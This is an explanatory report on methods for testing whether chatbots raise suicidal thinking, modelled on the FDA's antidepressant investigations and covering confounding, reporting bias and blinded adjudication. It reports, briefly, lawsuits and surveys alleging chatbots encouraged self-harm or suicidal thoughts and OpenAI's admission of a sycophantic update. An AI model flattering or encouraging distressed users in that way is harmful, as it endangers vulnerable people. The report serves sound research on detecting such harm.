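# Detecting whether chatbots raise suicidal thinking, with lessons from antidepressant trials

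## The question, and why antidepressants are the precedent

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, code and recipes, and also to talk about how they feel. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users used them for mental health. Some of those users are having suicidal thoughts, and since 2024 families have filed lawsuits claiming that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death.

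Whether chatbots make suicidal thinking or behaviour more common among their users is an empirical question, and a hard one. Many people have suicidal thoughts with no chatbot anywhere in the story, and no single death can show what would have happened otherwise. Medicine ran into nearly the same difficulty with antidepressants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, began looking into it in 1990 and had a clear answer for children and adolescents only in 2004. (Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

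### Three questions that people confuse

Some researchers study whether chatbots respond well to suicidal messages. They usually run vignette studies, in which they write a message from an imagined person in distress, send it to a chatbot, and grade the reply against what a clinician should do. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health, and the vignette studies among them found replies that fell short of clinical standards. These studies involve no actual users, so they assess only the text of the replies and can't show how the replies affect people.

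Others ask whether a chatbot recognises a user at risk, including one who has not said so. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explain why this is difficult. Some people say they want to die, while others say only that they feel like a burden or cut off from everyone. Past behaviour is the best predictor, but most AI systems have no access to a user's history. People also move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. Clinicians are not good at prediction either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that of a hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

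This report is about the effect of use, meaning whether people who use a chatbot go on to have more suicidal thoughts, or act on them more often, than the same people would have without it. Good results on answering and recognising do not settle this, because a chatbot that offers a crisis line every time someone mentions suicide and never misses a user at risk could still raise the risk. That could happen if long nightly sessions cut into people's sleep and friendships, or if conversations that never touch on suicide leave someone more hopeless. A current lawsuit alleges something similar. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation acting for the family, claims that a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems died after ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into months of philosophical conversation. If that account is right, a test made up of openly suicidal messages could have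 missed the harm.

Poor vignette scores are also inconclusive. They are a good reason to fix the replies, but they aren't evidence that users end up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. A chatbot with clumsy replies might lower the risk on balance if its users would otherwise have talked to nobody. And a reply that looks safe to a grader may not be safe for the person who gets it. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a system that cuts off the conversation may in effect abandon a user during a crisis.

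### The terms

The FDA calls the outcome suicidality. It covers suicidal ideation (thoughts of wanting to be dead or of killing oneself) and suicidal behaviour (preparatory acts, suicide attempts and suicides). Ideation is passive when someone wishes to be dead without intending to act on it, and active when they think of killing themselves. Suicidality does not mean death by suicide, though it is easily misread that way. Nobody died by suicide in the trials behind the FDA's warning about children. Self-injury without any wish to die is separate from suicidality, but often occurs in the same people.

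The best evidence on whether a drug causes suicidality comes from randomised placebo-controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, an identical-looking tablet with no active ingredient. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, including in how ill they are, what is going on at home, and things nobody thought to measure. If more people then become suicidal in the drug group, and the difference is bigger than chance would easily produce, the drug is the likely cause.

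A risk ratio is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. In *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*, Laughren (2006), who ran the FDA's psychiatry division, reports that on average 4% of young patients taking an antidepressant had a suicidal event in their first few months of treatment, compared with 2% of those taking placebo. The risk ratio is about 2, and the difference is two extra people in every hundred. A parent deciding about treatment probably wants the difference, because a doubled risk can be large or tiny depending on the starting risk.

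Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people, so it needs a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Laughren describes a study of severely depressed adults in which those on antidepressants had 0.90 times the odds of suicide of those who were not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.55. (For an event this rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly the same.) The drugs might have cut suicides almost in half or raised them by about half, so it is a mistake to report this result as "no effect".

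### What happened with antidepressants

Psychiatrists had long worried about this. Laughren quotes a 1960 textbook warning that the risk of suicide becomes serious again as patients begin to recover. The popular explanation was that the drugs restore energy before they lift mood, which leaves a person still in despair but newly able to act on it. This was plausible, but nobody had shown that the effect existed. For decades the standard label included advice to supervise high-risk patients closely at the start of treatment, but no clear statement that the drug itself might be the problem.

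The argument intensified in 1990, when the Harvard psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues described six patients who, they believed, had become suicidal because of fluoxetine, sold as Prozac. Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, reviewed its trials, and the FDA reviewed the reports that doctors and patients had sent in. In September 1991 the agency put the question to a committee of outside advisers. The committee listened for several hours to members of the public, most of them relatives of people who had died while taking Prozac. FDA staff then presented a very large number of reports of suicidality on the drug, and showed that the reporting tracked Teicher's paper and the publicity around it. A speaker from the National Institute of Mental Health argued that depression itself brings suicidality. Lilly's pooled trial data showed no increase. Most of the committee found no clear evidence of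 a raised risk in adults and recommended no change to the label.

This was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence presented, and most new evidence over the next decade was consistent with it. Two groups of researchers compared suicides or suicide attempts in adult trials and found no difference between drug and placebo. The FDA found the same for suicides in 251 trials of nine drugs, though Laughren concedes that there were too few deaths for the analysis to be very informative.

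In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators an analysis of its trials of paroxetine (Paxil in the US, Seroxat in Britain) in children and adolescents, in which suicidal events were more common on the drug than on placebo. That June the British regulator advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. The FDA gave similar advice and asked the makers of other antidepressants for their data. It then pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients, which produced the 4% and 2% rates above and a pooled risk ratio of 1.95. Laughren calls this the first systematic demonstration of a causal link. In September 2004 the advisory committee recommended a boxed warning, the strongest the FDA can put on a label. The FDA ordered the warning the following month, and it was on the packaging early in 2005. Researchers still dispute how the warning affected treatment and suicide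 rates.

The FDA then returned to adults, analyzing 372 trials with almost 100,000 patients. The added risk shrank with age, and the drugs looked, if anything, protective among the elderly. In May 2007 the agency asked manufacturers to extend the warning to people aged 18 to 24.

The committee at the 1991 meeting had asked about one drug's effect on adults as a whole, among whom there was little harm to find. The harm was concentrated among the young, so an average over everybody could hide it. A study that compares all chatbot users with all non-users risks missing harm concentrated in one group in the same way.

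### Why chatbots raise the same problem

People start antidepressants because they are depressed, so as a group they would have more suicidality than other people even if the drugs had no effect. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. It very likely applies to chatbots too, since some people open one because they are in distress. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal ideation or delusions. That figure measures distress among users but doesn't show how much of it came from using ChatGPT. To know that, we would need the base rate, which is how often similar people reach the same state over the same period without ChatGPT.

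The harm is also too rare for a modest study to detect reliably, but grave enough to justify a larger one. Even with 251 antidepressant trials, the FDA could not conclude much about deaths, so a study that follows a few hundred chatbot users for a month almost certainly could not either.

The product may also help some people and hurt others. Laughren thought that antidepressants might raise the risk early and lower it later. Chatbots could easily have mixed effects too. They are available at any hour, and some people in crisis avoid hotlines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in hospital. A chatbot that listens and suggests where to get help could matter a lot to them. Someone else might turn to an always-available chatbot instead of a friend who would have noticed that something was wrong. If both happen, a warning that frightens everyone away from chatbots would harm the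 people they help.

As in 1991, public concern began with individual deaths. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died in 2024 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A California judge placed 12 suits against OpenAI under common management (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026), and the group had grown to 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These claims are all allegations, and neither a settlement nor an order to group cases is a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

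OpenAI responded to the states that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections which many rival products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Both sides could have their facts right, and we still wouldn't know whether ChatGPT raises suicidality. A verdict wouldn't tell us either, because a jury decides what probably happened to one person, and suicide seldom has one cause, as the psychiatrist Dr Hyler stresses in Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025). A regulator needs to know how many more people, if any, become suicidal across the whole population of users.

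### Where the analogy is weak

Chatbots have no fixed dose, unlike fluoxetine capsules, which contain the same drug for every patient in a strength printed on the box. Researchers can count minutes or messages, but two people who each spend an hour a day with ChatGPT may have very different conversations, because its replies depend on what each person writes.

Chatbot trials also lack a placebo, because nobody has an inert chatbot that users would mistake for a real one. A researcher can compare a chatbot with another chatbot, a page of advice or nothing, but each comparison measures a different effect, and participants can usually tell what they have been given. Those who know they are using a chatbot may then describe their mood differently because they expect it to help or have read about the lawsuits.

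Chatbots also keep changing. The FDA could pool trials from different years because the drugs had stayed the same. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 with guardrails meant to stop harmful conversations from escalating, and Diel and colleagues note that early independent analyses still found risks of harm in the updated version. A careful two-year study may well produce a solid result about a model that is no longer available.

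The FDA also had the advantage that the trials already existed. Companies must run them to get a drug approved, so the agency could go back to data collected for other purposes. There is no such archive for general-purpose chatbots. According to Diel and colleagues, the existing reviews of benefits mostly cover chatbots that researchers deployed as mental health tools, often with clinicians watching. Most of the reported harm, however, involves people using general-purpose products on their own.

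Unlike an antidepressant, a chatbot records the conversations in which users express distress. Dr Hyler discusses Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. He had told his therapist that he was not having suicidal thoughts, but according to court filings, his conversations with ChatGPT contained more than 200 mentions of suicide. No antidepressant trial had evidence like that, and it gives researchers a real opportunity, but it can also mislead them. People who don't use chatbots leave no transcripts, so anyone who compares suicidal statements in chat logs with what non-users tell a doctor will find more suicidality among users even if chatbots change nothing. This is ascertainment bias, a false difference that arises because events are more likely to come to light in one group. The FDA's advisers faced a version of it in 1991, when the reports about Prozac followed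 the publicity.

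## What case reports and surveys can show

The first reports about fluoxetine were what drug regulators call a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not to prove that it does. Much of the evidence on chatbots is at the same stage and consists of news stories, accounts from users and their families, and surveys.

### Six patients on fluoxetine

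*Emergence of Intense Suicidal Preoccupation During Fluoxetine Treatment* (Teicher, Glod and Cole, 1990) describes five outpatients and one inpatient, aged 19 to 62, who developed intense suicidal thoughts 12 to 50 days after starting fluoxetine. All had histories of depression and most had previously had suicidal thoughts, but none was actively suicidal when treatment began. In most of them, the thoughts took two months or more to clear completely after they stopped taking the drug.

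The authors thought this was more than coincidence mainly because all six patients had taken older antidepressants and none had ever reacted like this. They were not convinced that worsening depression explained the thoughts, partly because two of the patients were still depressed at the time of writing but no longer actively suicidal. They also found no loss or abandonment that would account for the thoughts. They could not rule out other medicines, since only two patients were on fluoxetine alone when the thoughts began.

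According to Healy (2003), a psychiatrist and prominent critic of these drugs, the same group later described a problem that grew with the dose, cleared up when patients stopped taking fluoxetine and came back when they restarted it. That is about as strong as evidence from case reports gets. But depression comes and goes by itself, and critics of the reports pointed out that these patients had complicated histories.

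A series like this can show that a possible harm deserves closer study, and roughly where to look. Teicher and colleagues noticed that four of the six patients had disturbing inner restlessness, and that none was doing especially well on fluoxetine. They began warning their own patients and advised other doctors to ask about suicidal thoughts, which was sensible whether or not the drug had caused them.

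The paper reports that the reaction occurred in 3.5% of the authors' fluoxetine patients (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.5%), but this rate isn't trustworthy. Six cases at 3.5% implies about 170 patients. They were patients of psychiatrists at a specialist hospital, so they were probably more ill than most people on the drug. The authors also calculated the rate because they had noticed a cluster, whereas a clinic with no cases had no reason to publish a rate of zero. The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for the unusual patients or the selective reporting.

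The 3.5% rate also has no comparison group, so it could be entirely due to the drug or not due to it at all. Suicidal events also occur in patients not taking the drug. In the trials of young patients that the FDA later pooled, about 2% of those on placebo had one, though the patients and the definition were different.

### Looking for excess reports

One hospital sees few patients, so regulators gather reports from everywhere. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) took in nearly 12 million case records between 2017 and 2023. Analysts can't calculate a risk from them, because the system doesn't record how many people took a drug without trouble, and nobody knows how many events went unreported. They can check whether suicidality makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. For that they sort the reports into a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers:

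| | Reports of suicidality | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 400 | d = 19,600 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d), which here is 0.0417 ÷ 0.0204, or about 2.04, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.8. In *Pharmacovigilance of SSRIs in Children and Adolescents with Depression*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a result as a signal only if it had at least three reports, a ratio of 2 or more and a confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented drug just meets these criteria. Du, Liu and colleagues applied them to two decades of FDA reports on four antidepressants in under-18s. Psychiatric events, including suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and self-injury, gave the most consistent signals. They warn that such an analysis can't show causation.

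The table doesn't include the number of people taking the drug, so a ratio of 2.04 doesn't mean that the drug doubles the risk. Suppose 500 of the 960 other reports were about nausea, and a new coating on the tablet prevented them. The ratio would rise to about 4.3, with the same number of suicidal patients as before.

Eugene (2024), in *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium*, used reports on 162,183 patients to test whether the FDA's boxed warning still holds. Among children and adolescents, there were 470 cases with suicidality and 5,712 without. Among adults aged 25 to 64, there were 2,569 with and 98,325 without, which gives a crude odds ratio of about 3.1 for the younger group. After adjustment for sex, country, drug and other factors, the odds ratio was 7.38 for children and adolescents (95% confidence interval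 6.02 to 9.05) and 3.49 for people aged 18 to 24 (2.65 to 4.59). The model lets the effect of age vary by drug, so the 7.38 seems to apply to children on fluoxetine, the reference drug, and the figure for many of the other drugs would be lower.

Eugene concludes that the warning is still valid. It may be, but these data can't establish that. Everyone in the analysis was on an antidepressant or lithium, so it compares age groups, not treatment with no treatment. Perhaps children have fewer of the other problems that appear in adult reports. The analysis also includes people who were suicidal before they took the drug. Among patients whose listed reason for treatment was a suicide attempt, 58.6% were counted as cases of suicidality.

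The most instructive result is for lithium, which Eugene included because it is known to protect against suicidality. Its reporting ratio was 1.54, higher than fluoxetine's. Doctors tend to prescribe lithium to people with severe mood disorders, so taking the ratio at face value would mistake the effect of their illness for an effect of the drug.

### What publicity does to the numbers

If a television documentary about the invented drug prompted twice as many families to report suicidality, the 40 in the table would become 80 and the ratio would rise from 2.0 to 4.1, even though the drug had not become more dangerous.

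Something like this probably happened with SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes fluoxetine and paroxetine. Dubrall, Fekete and colleagues counted reports of suicidality, self-harm or overdose in people under 25 in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* (2023). From 1978 to 2003, they found 61 reports in the United States and 50 in the European Union. By the end of 2019, the totals were 1,630 and 1,173. American reports about paroxetine peaked in 2004 and 2005, when regulators were issuing their warnings.

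Publicity was one cause of the increase in reports, but prescriptions also rose over the same years, online forms made reporting easier, and the EU widened its definition of an adverse reaction in 2012. Dubrall and colleagues assessed the 1,173 European reports one by one and judged the drug to be at least a possible cause in only 362. The yearly number of these confirmed reports rose only slightly. Patients submitted none of the confirmed reports before 2004 and 36.6% of those after 2008. In Germany, confirmed reports stayed roughly level from 2009 to 2019, while prescriptions to people aged 12 to 24 more than doubled.

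A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. Doctors rarely report a harm they don't suspect, so a dangerous product could go for years with hardly any reports.

### Reports about chatbots

Chatbots have no equivalent of FAERS, and existing laws require companies to report very little of this kind of harm, so most of the public record comes from journalists. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article on a suicide prevention website, counts 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023 and notes that a link does not establish cause. It also describes people who say ChatGPT helped them dramatically through a suicidal crisis. Crises that end without harm rarely make the news, so these cases are less likely to become public than suicides are.

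A count of 11 is hard to interpret without a base rate. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 10,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on risk. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 1,000 more deaths, and journalists might still hear of only a handful. They could therefore count 11 whether or not the chatbot raised the risk.

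Counts in AI incident databases have the same weakness. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count reflects how readily people report incidents and how many people use the system, as well as how often use leads to harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then checking whether harm per exposure has risen or fallen.

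One of their test cases is the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal ideation or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user came to it for support. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, they found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated harm count rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the twelve matches for 2025 concerned individual people. Three were safety tests and three were composite reports covering many people or chatbots, and two of those composites produced nearly the whole increase. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply, so it is odd to count such people as harmed.

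A similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They treat such counts only as a lower bound, and base their trend on other figures, mostly OpenAI's. To estimate exposure, they take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and apply it to all US chatbot users. That gives roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then use OpenAI's published rates of undesired replies in tests to estimate that the share of bad replies was about 60% until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of that year. This puts harmful conversations at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations tripled,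 while the share that were harmful fell from 60% to about a third. They classify the trend as "Mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allow for uncertainty in the inputs, that label gets 58.6% of the weight, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

Separating harm from exposure improves on counting headlines, but the result is less informative than it looks. Because the 0.15% stays fixed, the exposure trend reflects only growth in users, and the fall in harm per exposure reflects only OpenAI's report that its newer models reply better. OpenAI measured those replies on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The analysis also counts bad replies as harm and doesn't measure whether users became more suicidal.

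Accounts from users and families at least describe what happened to people. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Ninety-five were first-hand and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of clinicians coded each account. They found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, suicidal ideation in 11 and death by suicide in four, all four second-hand.

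The 6% from dividing 11 by 185 is meaningless because people wrote to the group to report harm, nobody checked the diagnoses, and the form for relatives had tick-boxes for psychosis, job loss and divorce but none for suicidal thoughts. Morrin and colleagues rightly call their findings "preliminary signal detection". Like the fluoxetine series, the accounts are most useful for deciding where to look next. Most of the harm with a reported date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The update could be a cause, or the dates could just follow the growth in use. A researcher with better data could test whether the update contributed.

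### Surveys, and who turns to a chatbot

Surveys have an advantage over these reports because they include people to whom nothing bad happened. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey with the most alarming figures, conducted by Hinduja and Patchin among 3,466 US adolescents. More than 60% had used conversational chatbots. The survey also found that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The summary doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all the adolescents or only of the users, so 13.0% could be about 450 young people or perhaps 270. Either number would be a good reason to examine what chatbots say to teenagers. But these are adolescents' own descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour, and they don't show how many became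 suicidal afterwards, or how many would have done so anyway.

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) compared heavier users with other people. In April and May 2025 they asked 20,847 adults how often they used AI and gave them a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. About 10% used AI every day. Of these, 32.0% had at least moderate depression, against 25.9% of everyone else. Adjusted for age, income, education and other background, the odds were 1.29 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Daily users scored about one point higher than non-users on a scale that runs to 27. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, although you would expect them to if each extra session did damage.

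The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it measured everyone once, so it can't show whether AI use or depression came first. AI use may make some people depressed, or depressed people may turn to AI (reverse causation). Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both explanations equally well.

A related problem is confounding by indication, in which people already at risk seek out the product. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on suicidal thinking and that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Suppose also that 10% of the lonely people and 2% of the rest have suicidal thoughts, and that half of the lonely people use the chatbot but only a quarter of the rest do. Then 14 of the 300 users (4.7%) have suicidal thoughts, compared with 22 of the 700 non-users (3.1%). The risk ratio is about 1.5 even though the chatbot has no effect. Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would remove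 the difference, but researchers can do this only if they asked about loneliness. Perlis and colleagues note that they could not exclude confounding by earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. They were generally less inclined to use a chatbot than to turn to friends, family or professionals. But the more severe their anxiety, the more inclined they were to use a chatbot, which was not true of the other sources of help. The sample is tiny and the answers concern intentions, so the study can't show how chatbots affect people. It does suggest that, among people who are already depressed or anxious, chatbots attract those with more severe anxiety.

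The same pattern appears with ordinary internet use. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* describes an earlier comparison of 165 people who had gone online for such reasons with 125 who had not. Those who had gone online reported more depression and suicidal ideation, but we would expect this even if nothing they read there harmed them.

What people use AI for also matters. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and the difference was slightly larger for those who used it for writing or programming. Those who used it for translation had fewer symptoms. Translation is unlikely to protect against depression, so these differences probably have a lot to do with which students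 need which kind of help.

Surveying the same people more than once helps show whether distress or chatbot use came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That favours reverse causation. But the study came out in 2024, before many of the products now in dispute, and an average over all adolescents could hide harm to a few. *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety* (Perlis, 2026) describes an attempt to follow 19,099 US adults over several months, but 83.7% dropped out before the follow-up.

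Confounding by indication usually makes a product look worse than it is, so a reassuring result can be more convincing. In the *Prospective Study of Fluoxetine Treatment and Suicidal Behavior in Affectively Ill Subjects*, the patients who took fluoxetine had been more severely ill beforehand but showed somewhat less suicidal behaviour, though the difference could have been due to chance. With AI, confounding could bias results in either direction. Perlis and colleagues found that daily users were richer and better educated than other people. Such people tend to be less depressed to begin with, so a crude comparison could also hide harm.

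The ninth question on their questionnaire is how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The published results combine the answer with those about other symptoms of depression in a total score. A separate figure for this question would at least be about suicidal thoughts, though all the same objections about who uses AI and why would apply.

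## How the FDA reclassified suicidal events in old trials

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a product, but someone still has to decide which events count as suicidal. The antidepressant trials had no common rule for this. In the paroxetine trials, GlaxoSmithKline had classified events that suggested suicidality as "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. In another trial, a girl's slap to her own face was recorded as a suicide attempt.

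A count based on labels like these could be too high or too low, and the FDA could not tell which. So in 2004, outside experts reclassified hundreds of old events without knowing who had taken the drug, a method called blinded adjudication.

### Why the FDA did not trust the companies' counts

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. The trial doctor describes it in their own words, and the company then files it under a standard term, so that "queasy" and "felt sick" both count as nausea. GlaxoSmithKline filed possibly suicidal events under "emotional lability", which also covered other kinds of behaviour, so the problem was hard to see in its summary tables. The FDA doctor reviewing the paroxetine trials noticed this anyway and asked the company to list the possibly suicidal events separately. According to Laughren's *Background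 Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004), that request led to the analysis that alarmed regulators in 2003.

In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their own trials in the same way. The companies interpreted the instructions differently. None fully explained which events it had left out and why, and most had excluded accidental injuries without further review. When FDA staff asked about this, one company sent a list that included a child who had injured himself with a pencil during a test. That may well have been an accident, but the FDA wanted enough detail to be sure. At least one company knew which patients were on the drug when it classified some of its events. Some companies called nearly everything they found a suicide attempt, even when the records contained far too little information to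 justify it.

The FDA's first recount was no better, because the reviewer also knew which treatment each patient had received. For one drug, it gave a strong signal where the company's analysis gave a weak one. The agency briefly considered reclassifying the events itself, but it lacked the expertise, and most of the staff who might have done the work had already seen many of the cases. It hired a team at Columbia University instead. The preliminary figures that the advisory committee saw in February 2004 still relied on the companies' classifications, as the FDA (2004) acknowledged in its notice of the September meeting.

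### How wrong labels distort a risk ratio

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and that 40 and 20 of them become suicidal. The true risk ratio is 2. Here is what various mistakes would do to it:

| Labelling | Cases on drug | Cases on placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 40 | 20 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| Half of the cases missed in both groups | 20 | 10 | 2.0 (0.9 to 4.3) |
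| 30 accidents in each group counted as suicidal | 70 | 50 | 1.4 (0.98 to 2.0) |
| 10 cases on the drug dismissed as accidents | 30 | 20 | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| 20 harmless scrapes on the drug counted as suicidal | 60 | 20 | 3.0 (1.8 to 4.9) |

Reviewers who favour neither group can still miss half of the cases in both. This doesn't change the ratio but makes it much less certain. The confidence interval now includes 1, so a real risk could be mistaken for chance. Reviewers can also count accidents as suicidal, which moves the ratio towards 1 because accidents are equally common in both groups.

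In the last two rows, the mistakes affect only one group. An employee who knows which patients are on the company's drug might judge unclear cases in the drug's favor, perhaps without noticing. A drug that makes children restless might cause more accidental scrapes, which careless labeling would count as suicide attempts. The FDA needed a wide search to catch missed cases, strict definitions to keep accidents out, and raters who didn't know who had taken the drug.

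### From company files to the expert panel

The companies first searched the text of their trial records for word stems connected with suicide, self-injury and overdose. They could discard a hit if the stem was just part of an unrelated word. This gave 114 possibly suicidal events.

A text search finds only events that a doctor described in the expected words. The FDA therefore added all accidental injuries, all overdoses and all serious adverse events, which include anything life-threatening and any hospital stay. That brought the total to 427. One of the added cases was an 11-year-old boy who had threatened to harm himself. His record listed only worsening depression, and the FDA found his case because he had been in hospital.

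The extra events also made the review fairer. If the experts had received only the original 114 events, they would have known that someone already suspected each one was suicidal.

For each event, the companies wrote a short narrative from the trial forms and other sources such as hospital records. When they had the information, they included the patient's age and sex, any earlier suicidality, current stresses and any family history of suicide. The FDA had learned from its first request and this time told the companies to account for every patient they left out.

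FDA staff then removed anything that might reveal the treatment: the names of the drug and the company, the patient's diagnosis, and whether the patient was on drug or placebo. They also removed the names of all other medicines, because a remedy for a typical side effect could reveal the drug. The Columbia researchers deleted the labels that the company and the trial doctor had given each event, including whether they had called it serious.

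The panel had nine specialists in suicide who had not worked on the trials and were not employed by Columbia. They trained by teleconference and on practice cases, and then three of them rated each event independently. Nine people can form 84 groups of three, and the Columbia team spread the events so that each group rated only about five, which kept any three raters with the same unusual habits from affecting many of the results.

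If the three raters disagreed about an event, they reviewed its narrative again. If they still disagreed, they discussed it on a phone call led by another expert. The final classification was sometimes one that only a single rater had chosen at first. They would have classified any event they could not agree on as indeterminate, but they eventually agreed on all of them.

According to the FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project*, neither the expert panel nor Columbia would analyse the ratings. This separation was sensible because people calculating a risk ratio can see which way a borderline case would move it, and that could influence how they rate the case.

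### The categories, and how to judge intent

The panel used the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), an eight-category scheme developed by Kelly Posner and her colleagues at Columbia. The FDA's main outcome included only events that were definitely suicidal, and a broader outcome also included events that might have been suicidal.

| C-CASA category | What it covers | Main outcome | Broader outcome |
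|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | A death from self-injury with at least some intent to die | None occurred | None occurred |
| Suicide attempt | A potentially self-injurious act with at least some intent to die, even if it causes no injury | Yes | Yes |
| Preparatory act | A step towards an attempt that goes beyond words but stops before any harm can begin | Yes | Yes |
| Suicidal ideation | Suicidal thoughts, whether passive or active | Yes | Yes |
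| Self-injury, intent unknown | Self-injury for reasons the rater can't determine | No | Yes |
| Not enough information | Too little detail to tell whether the event was suicidal or deliberate self-harm | No | Yes |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Deliberate self-injury for another reason, such as relief from distress | No | No |
| Other | Accidents, and medical or psychiatric events with no self-harm or suicidality | No | No |

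An event's category depends on the patient's intent, so two children with the same injury belong in different categories if one wanted to die and the other wanted relief from a painful feeling. Most of the narratives did not say what the patient had intended, so the raters often had to infer it.

Raters could infer a wish to die in two ways. Some acts were so dangerous, and so clearly not accidents, that no other explanation was reasonable. Otherwise, a rater needed two weaker pieces of evidence, such as the circumstances of the act, earlier attempts or self-injury, or a family history of suicide. Raters were instructed to choose the probable category rather than one that was merely possible.

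Raters could overrule a patient's own account of what she intended. One girl said she had acted on impulse while angry with her parents and had not meant to kill herself. The panel still classified the event as a suicide attempt because what she had done was so dangerous. Overruling a patient is uncomfortable, but frightened or ashamed teenagers do not always admit what they intended, and raters who accepted every denial would miss some real attempts.

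Raters who consider a patient's history are more likely to count an ambiguous injury as a suicide attempt if the child has made one before. Random assignment makes this mostly harmless in a trial, but this tendency can bias a comparison between people who chose to use a chatbot and people who didn't. If more of the users had been suicidal before, these raters would find more attempts among them, even if the events themselves were identical.

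When a patient had more than one event, the FDA counted only the most severe, in this order: attempt, preparatory act, ideation, self-injury with unknown intent, not enough information, self-injury without suicidal intent. Otherwise one child with five events would have counted as much as five children with one each. However, the count no longer shows who was suicidal repeatedly. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, a study of how well automated methods find such cases in hospital records, adopted the same rule for visits to emergency departments.

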